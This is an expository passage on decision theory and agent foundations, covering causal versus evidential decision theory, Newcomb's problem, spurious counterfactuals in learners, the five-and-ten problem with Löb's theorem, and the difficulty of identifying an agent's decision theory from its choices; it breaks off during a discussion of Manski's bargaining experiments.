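# Untaken actions, spurious counterfactuals and the limits of identifying a learner's decision theory from its behaviour

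## What does it mean to say that a learner follows a decision theory?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions when it is uncertain what each would bring. Most of the philosophers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists who work on it start from the same method. The agent lists the possible outcomes of each available action, weights the value of each outcome by how probable it would be if the agent took that action, adds these up, and picks the action with the highest total. This method requires beliefs about actions that the agent will mostly never take. For example, someone choosing among five job offers has to estimate how each would turn out, but will only find out about the one they accept.

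For a *learner*, meaning an agent that changes its choices in response to the rewards it receives, the gap can be permanent. A learner sees only what follows the action it takes. Its expectations about the other actions, called its *counterfactual beliefs*, may be false or missing, and its behaviour can look exactly the same as long as it avoids those actions. This makes it hard for an observer to tell how the learner reasons, because the main schools of decision theory disagree about how an agent should form those expectations.

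### Supposing that one takes an action

In symbols, the common recipe gives each action a the value

V(a) = Σ P(o if a) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome (a number for how good it is by the agent's lights), and P(o if a) is the probability of that outcome on the supposition that the agent takes a. Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, writes down a neutral formula of this kind and argues that the rival schools differ only over how the agent should revise its beliefs when it makes the supposition.

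Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), to suppose an action is to imagine learning that one takes it. P(o if a) becomes the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), and the agent lets the news of its own action change its opinion about anything that correlates with the action. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the agent imagines that something reaches in from outside and sets the action, while everything the action cannot influence stays as it was. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as P(o | do(a)). With E for expected value, the two rules are:

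EDT: take the action with the highest E(U | a)

CDT: take the action with the highest E(U | do(a))

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) summarises evidential decision theory as choosing the action with the best news value, and causal decision theory as choosing the action with the best causal effect.

Evidential and causal agents usually choose the same action, but they can differ when a hidden fact s correlates with the action and is not affected by it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that an evidential agent weights the hidden fact by P(s | a), while a causal agent weights it by P(s). One of the paper's examples is a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also gives them unpleasant symptoms. An agent given a kitten would enjoy petting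 it, but people who pet kittens are more likely to have the parasite. The evidential agent therefore doesn't pet the kitten, while the causal agent does, because petting it doesn't cause infection.

Collins borrows a picture from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen that helps with actions the agent never takes. Each point on a table top represents a way the world might be, and mud is spread over the table, thicker where the agent thinks the world more likely to be. Conditioning on an action means wiping away all the mud outside the region where the agent takes it. Supposing the action causally, in the version that philosophers call imaging, means sliding the mud from each point outside the region to the nearest point inside. If the agent is certain it will not perform an action, there is no mud in that action's region, so wiping leaves a bare table. P(o | a) is then undefined, because it equals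 P(o and a) divided by P(a), and P(a) is zero. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, handle this by having EDT leave actions of probability zero out of consideration, while Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability. Sliding the mud still works, but where it lands depends on which possibilities the agent counts as nearest, and an agent that has never tried the action has no direct experience to correct that judgement.

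Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, argues that CDT and EDT share an account of value. *Evidential Decision Theory*, a chapter of Joyce's 1999 book in support of CDT, holds that any adequate theory of rational action needs an account of valuing in the form that EDT's founder, Richard Jeffrey, gave it. On this view, EDT's mistake lies in the "epistemic standpoint" from which it has agents evaluate their acts. Joyce also proved a general theorem linking an agent's preferences to the expected-utility formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the result is causal or evidential depending on how one interprets the probabilities in the formula. So two agents may agree on how good every outcome is and still rank their actions differently. An observer can't tell such agents apart by learning what they want, and has to learn how each one reasons when it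 supposes that it takes an action.

A decision theory can also use other suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, under which the agent supposes, for each possible output, that its decision procedure yields that output wherever anyone runs or simulates it. The agent then picks the output with the best results.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case for separating CDT from EDT, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces an opaque box and a transparent one, and may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and has put a large prize in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The transparent box always holds a small prize. A problem is *Newcomb-like* if its payoff depends both on the agent's act and on a prediction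 of that act or of the agent's general way of choosing.

The traditional prizes are a million dollars and a thousand. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, use smaller numbers that are easier to calculate with:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Player takes both boxes | 15 | 5 |

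A causal agent keeps the same belief about what the predictor did whichever action it considers. Let p be its probability that the predictor expected one-boxing. One-boxing is then worth 10p, and two-boxing is worth 15p + 5(1 − p) = 10p + 5. Two-boxing is worth 5 more for any p, so the causal agent takes both boxes.

An evidential agent treats its choice as evidence about the prediction. Suppose it thinks the predictor is right with probability q, whichever choice it makes. One-boxing then has an expected value of 10q. Two-boxing yields 5 when the predictor is right and 15 when it is wrong, so its expected value is 5q + 15(1 − q) = 15 − 10q. The agent therefore prefers one-boxing when q exceeds 0.75. At 99% accuracy, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use, the values are 9.9 for one-boxing and 5.1 for two-boxing. With the original dollar prizes, the threshold drops to 0.5005, which supports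 the remark by Everitt and colleagues that a predictor need only be slightly better than chance if the stakes are high enough.

In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor forecasts the player's *policy*, the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks an action in each situation. If a player one-boxes with probability p, the predictor also predicts one-boxing with probability p, independently of the action the player actually takes. Under any given policy, taking both boxes yields 5 more reward on average than taking one. Yet the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, which rises from 5 for a player who always takes both boxes to 10 for a player who always takes one.

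Philosophers have not settled who is right. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, criticises the disputants for rarely defining what it means for a theory to do well, and proposes measuring this by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker could impose the theory on a whole population. With the payoffs above, and assuming everyone's beliefs are accurate, EDT beats CDT on this measure only if imposing EDT instead of CDT would lower the probability of a forecast of two-boxing by more than 50 percentage points. We can ask which theory a learner follows without deciding which one it should follow.

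### A learner with one stored value per action

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its choices by trial and reward. Many of its methods are value-based: the learner stores an estimate, usually written Q(a), of the reward to expect from each action, and mostly takes the action whose estimate is highest. In a problem that presents the same situation over and over, with no consequences carried into the next round, a common rule for revising the estimates is

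Q(a) ← (1 − α) · Q(a) + α · r

where a is the action the learner has just taken, r is the reward that followed, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The new estimate is a blend of the old one and the latest reward. The full rule, *Q-learning*, adds a term for the value of the situation the learner finds itself in next; Bell and colleagues normally set the weight on the future to zero in one-situation problems, and the term disappears. Either way, the rule changes the estimate for the action just taken and leaves every other estimate where it was.

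In Newcomb's problem, such a learner might start with an estimate of 4 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing, have a learning rate of 0.1, and always take the action with the higher estimate. It then takes both boxes. The predictor knows its policy and has left the opaque box empty, so the learner receives 5, and its estimate for two-boxing falls to 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9. After the next round the estimate is 5.81, and it keeps falling towards 5 but never below it. The learner therefore never one-boxes, and its estimate for one-boxing stays at 4 however many rounds it plays.

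Nothing justifies the learner's estimate of 4 for one-boxing. One-boxing once, by surprise, against a predictor who expects two-boxing would pay 0, while a settled policy of one-boxing would pay 10. The learner started with the estimate of 4 and keeps it because it avoids one-boxing. A false or baseless belief that lasts because the learner avoids the action it concerns is a *spurious counterfactual*, and an action that the learner never chooses, or has stopped choosing, is an *untaken action*. The estimate still affects what the learner does. If it had been 5.5, the estimate for two-boxing would have dropped below it after seven rounds, and the learner would have taken one box on the eighth. The five-and-ten problem is a related but starker example, in which an agent takes five dollars over ten because of what it believes about taking the ten.

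It is also hard to say whether the 4 is an evidential or a causal estimate. According to MacDermott and colleagues, one can in principle build the model that EDT needs by watching similar agents make the same decision and recording how they fare. CDT needs something closer to a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns the actions and the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. An estimate might be called evidential or causal depending on which kind of data it was based on, but the 4 was not based on any data.

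### The designer, the calculation and the choices

"This learner follows CDT" can therefore mean several things. It may mean that the designer programmed the learner to use CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a machine can use the formula for EDT as a step-by-step procedure. The same is true of CDT, so a programmer can write either one into a learner. But the programmer of the learner above wrote only a rule for revising numbers and a rule for picking the largest. MacDermott and colleagues accordingly treat a system's decision theory as influenced by both its design and its training.

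The statement may instead concern the calculation inside the learner. Sjölander's framework has separate variables for the decision theory an agent follows (D), its subjective model of the world (M) and its act (A). If D is CDT and the model is m, then A is whichever action has the highest causal expected utility according to m; if D is EDT, A is whichever has the highest conditional expected utility according to m. The model exists before the act and helps cause it. Sjölander also allows D to influence M, since an agent that cares about causal effects may think about them more carefully.

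In its weakest sense, the claim that a learner follows CDT means only that it makes the choices CDT recommends. A learner's choices can match a theory that it doesn't use to calculate them. For example, a machine may be programmed with CDT but have a causal model that mistakenly includes an arrow from the player's act to the prediction. When this machine supposes that it one-boxes, it expects the prediction to match. It therefore values one-boxing at 10q and two-boxing at 15 − 10q, as an evidential agent does, and takes one box if the predictor is good. Conversely, an evidential agent that thinks the predictor is right only 60% of the time values one-boxing at 6 and two-boxing at 9, so it takes both boxes, as every follower of CDT does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more everyday example, in which a person confused about betting chooses among bets on a coin as if heads had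 a 60% chance, although the record of past tosses has led that person to believe the chance is 40%.

An experimenter sees A, or a long series of As, but usually wants to know D, because the calculation inside the learner, together with the learner's model, determines what it will do in situations it has not yet faced. Inferring the calculation from the choices is difficult.

### The diner who never orders the fish

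Suppose a woman eats at the same restaurant every Friday and always orders the lamb. Her waiter has kept ten years of receipts and wonders why she never orders the fish. She may have tried it once elsewhere and disliked it. She may think it is excellent but like the lamb even more. She may believe that fish makes her ill. She may have noticed that she only wants fish when she is already getting ill, so ordering it would be a sign that she was getting ill but wouldn't make her ill. Or she may never have thought about the fish at all.

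These explanations are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they predict exactly the same observable behaviour, in this case the same receipts. *Identification* is the opposite condition, in which enough data of the same kind would allow only one answer to the question asked. Receipts identify whether the woman usually has dessert, and a few more Fridays' worth would settle any doubt. But the waiter could not learn her opinion of the fish from ten more years of receipts for lamb. He would need a different kind of receipt, such as one from an evening when the kitchen had run out of lamb.

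An observer of the two-boxing learner can infer slightly more than the waiter can if the observer knows the revision rule, the learning rate, the starting estimate for two-boxing and that the learner always chooses the option with the higher estimate. From an endless run of two-boxing, the observer can then infer that the stored estimate for one-boxing is no higher than 5, though it could be 4, 0 or -1,000. Without that background knowledge, the observer cannot even infer that an estimate exists, because a machine built to take both boxes, with no estimate for one-boxing, would behave identically.

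*Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) begins from the more general doubt that if nobody can test counterfactuals, then perhaps nobody can test decision theories either. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a player takes one box or two, and nobody ever observes what the other choice would have paid on that occasion. This doubt concerns whether counterfactual beliefs are true, which is a separate question from whether a particular learner holds them. The 4 in the learner's memory is a fact about the machine, even if no one can check it against the payoff of a choice the machine did not make.

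## How can an agent take the smaller prize because of a belief about the larger one?

The two-boxing learner kept a baseless estimate because it never took the action that would have corrected it. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can go wrong even though it starts with a complete and accurate description of the world, including its own program. It can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money, so it should take the ten. Several reasonable-looking designs take the five instead because of what they conclude about taking the ten.

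Demski and Garrabrant (2019) present the problem in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. They compare ordinary decision theory to playing a video game. The player is outside the game, so they can work out what each button does without predicting which one they will press. An agent inside the world it is modelling can predict itself as it would any other object. Once it knows that it will take the five, it has to evaluate the ten by supposing something it knows to be false.

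### When the agent knows what it will do

The simplest failure affects evidential agents. If such an agent is certain that it will take the five, its probabilities conditional on taking the ten become 0/0, which is undefined. An agent can become this certain just by understanding itself well. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out that a deterministic agent in a deterministic world takes exactly one action, so a sufficiently accurate description of that world gives every other action a probability of zero. Demski and Garrabrant add that standard Bayesian reasoning makes this hard to avoid, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a known program will output.

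When an action's value is undefined, the agent's choice depends on how the programmer handles that case. Suppose the program leaves out actions of probability zero, as Yudkowsky and Soares have EDT do. An agent that is certain of taking the five then has only that action to consider, so it takes the five, and its certainty turns out to be correct. An agent certain of taking the ten would take the ten for the same reason.

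One possible repair is to leave the agent slightly unsure of what it will do. The division then works, but the answer may be useless. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that will almost certainly take a worse action, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent expects to take the ten only after such an accident, and that the damage would cost it 8 dollars through other bad decisions. Its expected value for the ten is then 10 − 8 = 2 dollars, against 5 for the five. It therefore takes the five, and it remains true that it would take the ten only when damaged.

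The agent is right that, in the rare cases where it takes the ten, it ends up with 2 on average. Its mistake is to use this figure to decide whether to take the ten now, with its hardware intact. A causal agent with a suitable model avoids the mistake because it supposes that something outside sets its action while its hardware stays intact. But Soares and Fallenstein object that nobody has said how to build such a model for an agent made of transistors, where the action is not a separate item that one can set. Demski and Garrabrant conclude more generally from the cosmic rays that uncertainty makes the agent's expectations well defined but doesn't make them reasonable. The agent would have to take the ten from time to time to get data about it.

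### The agent that searches for proofs

Demski and Garrabrant's main example uses proofs instead of probabilities. It consists of two short programs, an agent A and a universe U, which can be written like this:

```
Agent A:
    search for a long time for a proof of any sentence of the form
        (A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)
        where x and y may each be 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds one with x > y, output 5
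    otherwise, output 10

Universe U:
    if A outputs 10, output 10
    if A outputs 5, output 5
```

"A = 5" means that the agent's program outputs 5, which represents taking the five, and "U = x" means that the agent ends up with x dollars. Each program can refer to its own code and the other's through quining, a standard programming trick. The agent looks for proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. If it can prove that the five pays more than the ten, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

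The arrow stands for logical implication, which is weaker than the everyday "if". "A = 10 → U = 0" rules out only the case where A outputs 10 and U is not 0. If A doesn't output 10, the implication is true whatever comes after the arrow.

One would expect the search to fail, since the five doesn't pay more than the ten. It succeeds because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". Löb's theorem is

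□(□P → P) → □P

According to Löb's theorem, if the formal system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The system can therefore prove such statements only for sentences that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because we might expect a reliable system to be able to prove them for every sentence.

Let P be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)".

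1. Suppose that P has a proof, and that the agent searches for long enough to find it.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0. Since x is greater than y, the agent outputs 5.
3. When the agent outputs 5, the universe outputs 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent has not output 10, so "A = 10" is false, and "A = 10 → U = 0" is true for that reason alone. The second half of P is therefore true too.
5. So if P is provable, P is true: □P → P.
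6. Steps 1 to 5 used only the two programs and elementary logic. The formal system can go through the same steps, so it proves □P → P. In symbols, □(□P → P).
7. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. This no longer depends on the supposition in step 1.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*, and use "spurious counterfactual" for the same fault in settings without proofs. The agent takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten leads to nothing, and it could prove this only because it takes the five. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because an agent with very little time to search will find no proof and take the ten by default, while one with enough time will always take the five. The proof would still work if the larger prize were a thousand dollars, since none of its steps uses the prize's actual value.

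The agent has made no logical error. P is true, and so is the sentence "A = 10 → U = 10", which the agent could prove just by reading the universe's program. Both implications about the ten hold because the agent doesn't take it. The trouble comes from treating one of them as a statement of what the agent would have received if it had taken the ten. The two-boxing learner also had a poor estimate of what an untaken action would have yielded, but its behaviour only left that estimate uncorrected, whereas this agent's behaviour makes the sentence about the untaken action true.

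### The order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is slightly rigged, because a certain kind of proof makes the agent take the five, but no proof about the ten can make it take the ten in the same way. They also consider a more even-handed agent, which accepts the first proof it finds about what both actions pay and takes the action that pays more according to that proof. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the proof that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10 is only a few lines long.

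This protection is fragile. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) gives an early worked example. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory.) Action 1 pays 5 and anything else pays 10. A separate module gives the agent a proof that some action is best, and the agent checks the proof and takes that action. If the module looks only for a proof that action 1 is best, it will find one, by much the same argument as above, and the agent will take action 1. Every proof the module supplies is valid. In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov attributed the danger to the module skipping non-spurious proofs until it found the one it was searching for.

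A badly behaved module could also arise by accident. Suppose the universe carries out a long calculation before paying out the 10. A non-spurious proof that the other action pays 10 has to follow the whole calculation. The spurious proof stays about as short as before, because it doesn't depend on what happens when the agent doesn't take action 1. A module that starts with the shortest proofs may therefore find the spurious one first.

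Not every proof-searching agent is vulnerable. Fallenstein's 2013 workshop note *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* contrasts agents that compare actions with agents that look only for one that is good enough. Consider an agent that takes an action once it has proved that the action pays at least 7. If it took the five because it had proved that the five pays at least 7, it would get only 5, and the formal system would have proved a falsehood. A reliable system has no such proof. The agent relies only on a statement about the action it goes on to take, so an empty implication can't mislead it. It still needs a suitable target, because with a target of 4 it might take the five.

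Fallenstein doubts that realistic agents could prove which of all their actions is best. A more practical agent has a fallback action and departs from it only if it finds a proof that another action yields more. The problem then returns, because the agent again has to compare the action it takes with one it doesn't take. Demski and Garrabrant's agent has this design, with taking the ten as its fallback.

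### Agents with a provability oracle

Theorists often simplify these problems by giving the agent a *provability oracle*, a device that instantly determines whether a given sentence has a proof. No computer could contain one, but with an oracle the agent's choice doesn't depend on how long it searches for proofs. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a post from 2011, Slepnev used one to construct an agent that avoids spurious counterfactuals. The agent first checks whether the formal system proves that the agent will not take some action. If so, it immediately takes that action. This step is called the chicken rule, after the game of chicken. Otherwise, for each action, the agent finds a payoff that provably follows from taking it, then takes the action with the highest payoff.

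To see why this works in the five-and-ten problem, suppose the formal system proved "A = 10 → U = 0". It also proves "A = 10 → U = 10" from the universe's program, and U can't be both 0 and 10, so it would prove that the agent does not take the ten. The agent would respond to that proof by taking the ten at once, which would make the proved statement false. So if the system proves only truths, it doesn't prove "A = 10 → U = 0", and the agent finds only the true payoffs and takes the ten. Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem, in which the agent takes one box.

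The oracle alone isn't enough. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that have an oracle but no chicken rule. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one that provably follows from taking the action. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff.

Suppose such an agent tries 5 first when it evaluates the five, and 0 first when it evaluates the ten. If the system proved that the agent doesn't take the ten, it would also prove "A = 10 → U = 0". The agent would then store 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, so it would take the five. A proof that the agent doesn't take the ten would therefore guarantee that it doesn't. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so the agent takes the five.

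If the agent instead tries the highest payoff first for both actions, it takes the ten. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for agents of this kind, starting with the highest possible payoff is the only search order that guarantees the best available result whatever the actions' payoffs are. This order works much like the chicken rule, since any action that the agent provably doesn't take would appear to have the highest possible payoff. Benson-Tilsen was not entirely happy with the chicken rule, because it seems to have the agent deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. Slepnev later commented that agents with an oracle don't need the rule.

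### The right choice with a wrong belief

An agent may also take the ten and have a spurious belief about the five. For example, two agents of Benson-Tilsen's type may both try the payoffs in the order 10, 5, 0 and differ only in how they break ties. When both actions have the same stored payoff, one agent takes the ten and the other takes the five.

The agent that resolves ties in favour of the ten will store 10 as the payoff for taking the ten, because the universe's program implies that taking the ten yields 10. No payoff is higher than 10, so the agent will take the ten whatever it stores for the five. The formal system can prove this, so it can prove that the agent doesn't take the five, and therefore that "A = 5 → U = 10". The agent tries this sentence first for the five, so it stores 10 for the five as well.

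The agent that resolves ties in favour of the five also stores 10 for the ten. If it stored 10 for the five too, it would take the five and receive 5, and the system would have proved something false. A reliable system therefore has no proof of "A = 5 → U = 10", so the agent moves on to the next payoff and correctly stores 5 for the five.

| | Ties go to the ten | Ties go to the five |
|---|---|---|
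| Stored payoff for the ten | 10 | 10 |
| Stored payoff for the five | 10 | 5 |
| Action taken | the ten | the ten |

The first agent's belief about the five is false but harmless, since the agent takes the best action anyway. An observer would see both agents take the ten every time and could not tell that only one has the right value for the five. An agent's correct choices are therefore weak evidence that its counterfactual beliefs are correct.

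In a related case from Slepnev's 2012 post, the universe's long calculation ends in a payout of 0 instead of 10. Action 1, which pays 5, is now the best action, but the agent may still choose it because of the spurious proof. That proof would have led it to choose action 1 even if the other branch had paid 10.

People may also have harmless beliefs of this kind. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows that they will take the ten and asks themselves what would happen if they took the five. They might come up with an absurd answer, such as that they would have to be blind, but this does no damage because the five still looks worse. A formal agent can instead take the five and have an absurd belief about the ten. Demski and Garrabrant think it would be hard for a person to end up in that position, but they don't know what people do that prevents it.

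### A bet that never pays out

The agents discussed so far reason from proofs and know their own programs completely, but most learners do neither. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives a version of the problem for an agent that learns from experience.

A *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including ones that nobody has yet proved or disproved. We can think of it as a market in which computer programs trade contracts that pay 1 if a given sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Each day, a contract's price is the probability assigned to its sentence. A separate process keeps proving sentences, which settles the bets. The market is a logical inductor if no trader within a large class can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Traders who bet badly lose their money to better ones, so prices become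 more accurate over time.

Garrabrant's agent faces the choice between the five and the ten once a day. Its utility is a tenth of the sum it takes, so the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. On day n the agent asks the market for its expected utility given each action, and applies the rule

take the five if E(U | A = 5) > E(U | A = 10), and otherwise take the ten

We would hope that the agent ends up taking the ten, but Garrabrant shows that it may not, by describing a market in which one trader starts with most of the money. The trader uses conditional contracts, which are bets that are refunded if a stated condition fails. It bets heavily enough to keep the expected utility of taking the five at about 0.5, which is accurate, and that of taking the ten at about 0, which is far too low.

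The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the five. The bets about the five settle at the price the trader set, and the bets about the ten are void, so the trader has as much money as before and can do the same thing every day after that.

Suppose a poorer trader correctly values the ten at 1. It can buy contracts on the ten for almost nothing, and would gain nearly 1 on each if the agent ever took the ten. But the agent takes the five, and the poorer trader gets its small stake back. It never profits from being right, so it never becomes rich enough to move the price. The market normally corrects errors by making mistaken traders poorer, but that doesn't happen here. Garrabrant summarizes the obstacle as untaken actions not being observable.

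The construction shows that some logical inductors lead the agent to take the five forever, but not that most do or that such a trader is likely to appear. A commenter on Garrabrant's post asked whether the example was representative, and whether one could fix it by adding traders who keep the market's probability for every action above some minimum. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat replied that the behaviour of these markets is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. The proposed fix also wouldn't reduce the rich trader's wealth, because that trader loses money only when the agent actually takes the ten, however probable the market makes that action.

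Eisenstat also pointed out a fix for this version. The ten is provably worth 1, because the agent's utility is defined as a tenth of what it takes. If the market had to give proved sentences probability 1 and keep its prices consistent under simple logic, it would have to price the ten correctly. But the example was meant to illustrate problems in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience. Benson-Tilsen wrote that a proposal of his own for training logical inductors on counterfactuals also "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals".

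A learner can get stuck this way without a hostile trader. In the two-boxing learner from the previous section, the starting estimate of 4 had the same effect as the rich trader's bet, because nothing that happened after two-boxing could count against that estimate.

### Is the problem only a misuse of "if"?

Some readers find the five-and-ten problem artificial. In a discussion of *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, one commenter argues that it arises only because researchers have replaced the counterfactual "if" with the logical "if" so that they can work with proofs. The commenter finds it unsurprising that this substitution fails somewhere, and thinks almost any other kind of system would avoid the problem.

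The post's author replied that the standard alternatives also have problems. An evidential agent that is certain it will take the five has no defined value for taking the ten. A causal agent does have one, but calculates it by imagining something physically impossible. Suppose a demon will destroy the universe if it ever sees a violation of physics. The demon should make no difference, because nothing ever violates physics, but a causal agent that imagines itself taking a physically impossible action may conclude that the demon would destroy everything. The commenter accepted that the problem was broader than they had realised, but still thought it was hard only for particular systems.

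The objection works well against the Löb proof, which depends on an implication that is true only because its first part is false. It doesn't apply to Garrabrant's market, where the agent uses conditional expectations and the false price persists for lack of data. Demski and Garrabrant use the problem because it shows how little we understand about evaluating actions, even when everything about the world is known and the agent only has to pick the larger sum of money. They aren't predicting that future machines will be confused by knowing their own actions.

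If implication is the wrong tool, it is easy to replace in the five-and-ten problem. Benson-Tilsen notes that when the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, the agent could ask what payoff any program that outputs 10 would receive. The answer is 10, and spurious proofs don't affect it. We also know from outside that the ten is the better choice by imagining a different agent in the same situation. But Benson-Tilsen wanted agents that can recognise copies of themselves elsewhere in the world, as they might have to in Newcomb's problem if the predictor works by running the agent's program. Replacing the agent with a different program doesn't settle what happens to the copies.

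One also can't simply borrow a theory of counterfactuals from philosophy. Logic determines what a deterministic program outputs, so if an agent's program outputs 5, it is logically impossible for the agent to output 10. *Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny, 2018) describes the orthodox view, on which every counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause is true. "If the agent took the ten, it would get 10 dollars" and "if the agent took the ten, it would get nothing" would then both be true.

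Jenny argues against the orthodox view using examples from the theory of computation. No algorithm can decide which formulas of standard logic are valid, and none can decide which computer programs will eventually stop. It is true that if the first algorithm existed, the second would too, but false that if the first existed, there would be an algorithm for deciding every truth of arithmetic. So some statements about what would follow from an impossibility are true and others are false, and Jenny develops a theory of such statements about computability.

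An agent would need a similar theory that covers its own choices. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that no satisfactory one exists, and they aren't sure that one is possible. They also show that implication can mislead someone evaluating another agent. For example, a program might always output "Low" and receive 1, when it would have received 2 for "Medium" and 3 for "High". An evaluator who searches for proofs about the result of each choice can prove that the program doesn't choose Medium, and hence that if it chooses Medium, it receives 3. Depending on the order of the search, the evaluator may then report that Medium was the best choice.

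Levinstein and Soares defend functional decision theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, but they acknowledge that it still needs an account of logical counterfactuals to be fully specified. Demski has since argued, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, one can offer it a set of bets that it will accept and that are certain to lose it money. This suggests that EDT has the right counterfactuals. But Demski also calls the Troll Bridge problem, in which evidential agents that reason about their own proofs behave foolishly, "real and concerning". He suggests that agents may need to keep the two kinds of expectation distinct even if the numbers should agree.

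## How many different decision theories can explain the same choices?

Two agents can both take the ten every time even though only one of them has the right value for the five. An observer faces a similar puzzle in Newcomb's problem, but there the possible explanations also include different decision theories. Suppose a learner plays thousands of rounds against a predictor that has never been wrong, taking one box and receiving 10 each time. At least four kinds of agent would produce this record.

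| Agent | Reward it expects from one-boxing | Reward it expects from two-boxing | Why it takes one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential agent with correct beliefs | 10 | 5 | Taking both boxes would be a sign that the opaque box is empty |
| Causal agent with a false belief | 10 | 7 | It thinks that anyone who takes both boxes pays a fine of 8 |
| Greedy learner | 10 | 0 | Its estimate for two-boxing started at 0 and has never changed |
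| Agent that likes taking one box | 10 | 15 | It enjoys taking a single box as much as it would enjoy 6 more in reward |

The evidential agent must keep a tiny probability of taking both boxes, or its estimate for two-boxing would be undefined. The causal agent is confident that the opaque box holds 10 and would expect 15 from taking both, but it falsely believes there is a fine for doing so, which lowers its estimate to 7. The greedy learner always takes the action with the highest stored estimate. It chose one-boxing at first because its initial estimates were 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing, and the rewards have since raised the estimate for one-boxing to 10. The agent that likes taking one box has no false beliefs and knowingly accepts getting 5 less each time.

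If the observer assumes that the learner wants only reward and takes whichever action it expects to pay more, the record implies

expected reward from two-boxing ≤ 10

and nothing else about that expectation, however many rounds the observer watches. Without the assumption about what the learner wants, even the inequality goes, because the agent that likes taking one box expects 15.

### The rules agree about the action that the learner takes

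The record is uninformative in other cases too, because conditioning on an action the agent is certain to take changes no probabilities. EDT's weight for a hidden fact, P(s | a), therefore equals CDT's weight, P(s), and the two rules give that action the same value. They can disagree only about the other actions, and the learner receives no rewards from those.

An agent's choices depend on both its beliefs and its decision rule, so an observer can usually explain the same choices with a different rule by attributing different beliefs to the agent. The observer keeps the beliefs that experience has given the agent about the action it settled on, and changes the beliefs about each untaken action until the new rule ranks that action below the settled one.

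This works only if the beliefs attributed to the player can vary. Suppose the observer knows that the player accepts the payoff table, believes that its act cannot influence the prediction, and cares only about the reward. A CDT agent with these beliefs always takes both boxes, so a player who takes one box is not following CDT. The observer can infer this from the choice only by knowing the player's beliefs from some other source.

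The same rule can also lead to different choices, as when an evidential agent takes both boxes because it doubts the predictor. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions. The paper examines a player who evaluates actions by conditional expectation, as EDT does. The predictor works out a probability that the player will one-box, then fills the opaque box with that probability. If the player thinks the predictor has no more information than she has, she already knows what probability it will use. She then learns nothing new about the opaque box from her choice, so she prefers two-boxing. If she thinks the predictor has enough extra information to be nearly omniscient, she prefers one-boxing.

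### Fair proposers and cautious ones

Economists met this problem in bargaining experiments. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split money with a responder. They divide it as proposed if the responder accepts, and otherwise neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Charles Manski questioned that inference in *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games of proposal and response* (2002) and again in *Measuring Expectations* (2004).

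Manski imagines that every proposer has one of two goals. A selfish proposer cares only about their own payoff, while a fair one cares equally about both payoffs, which Manski represents by multiplying the two together. Each proposer also has one of three beliefs about how likely the responder is to accept an offer. The table gives the offer of c dollars, out of a sum of 12 dollars, that maximises expected utility for each combination of goal and belief.

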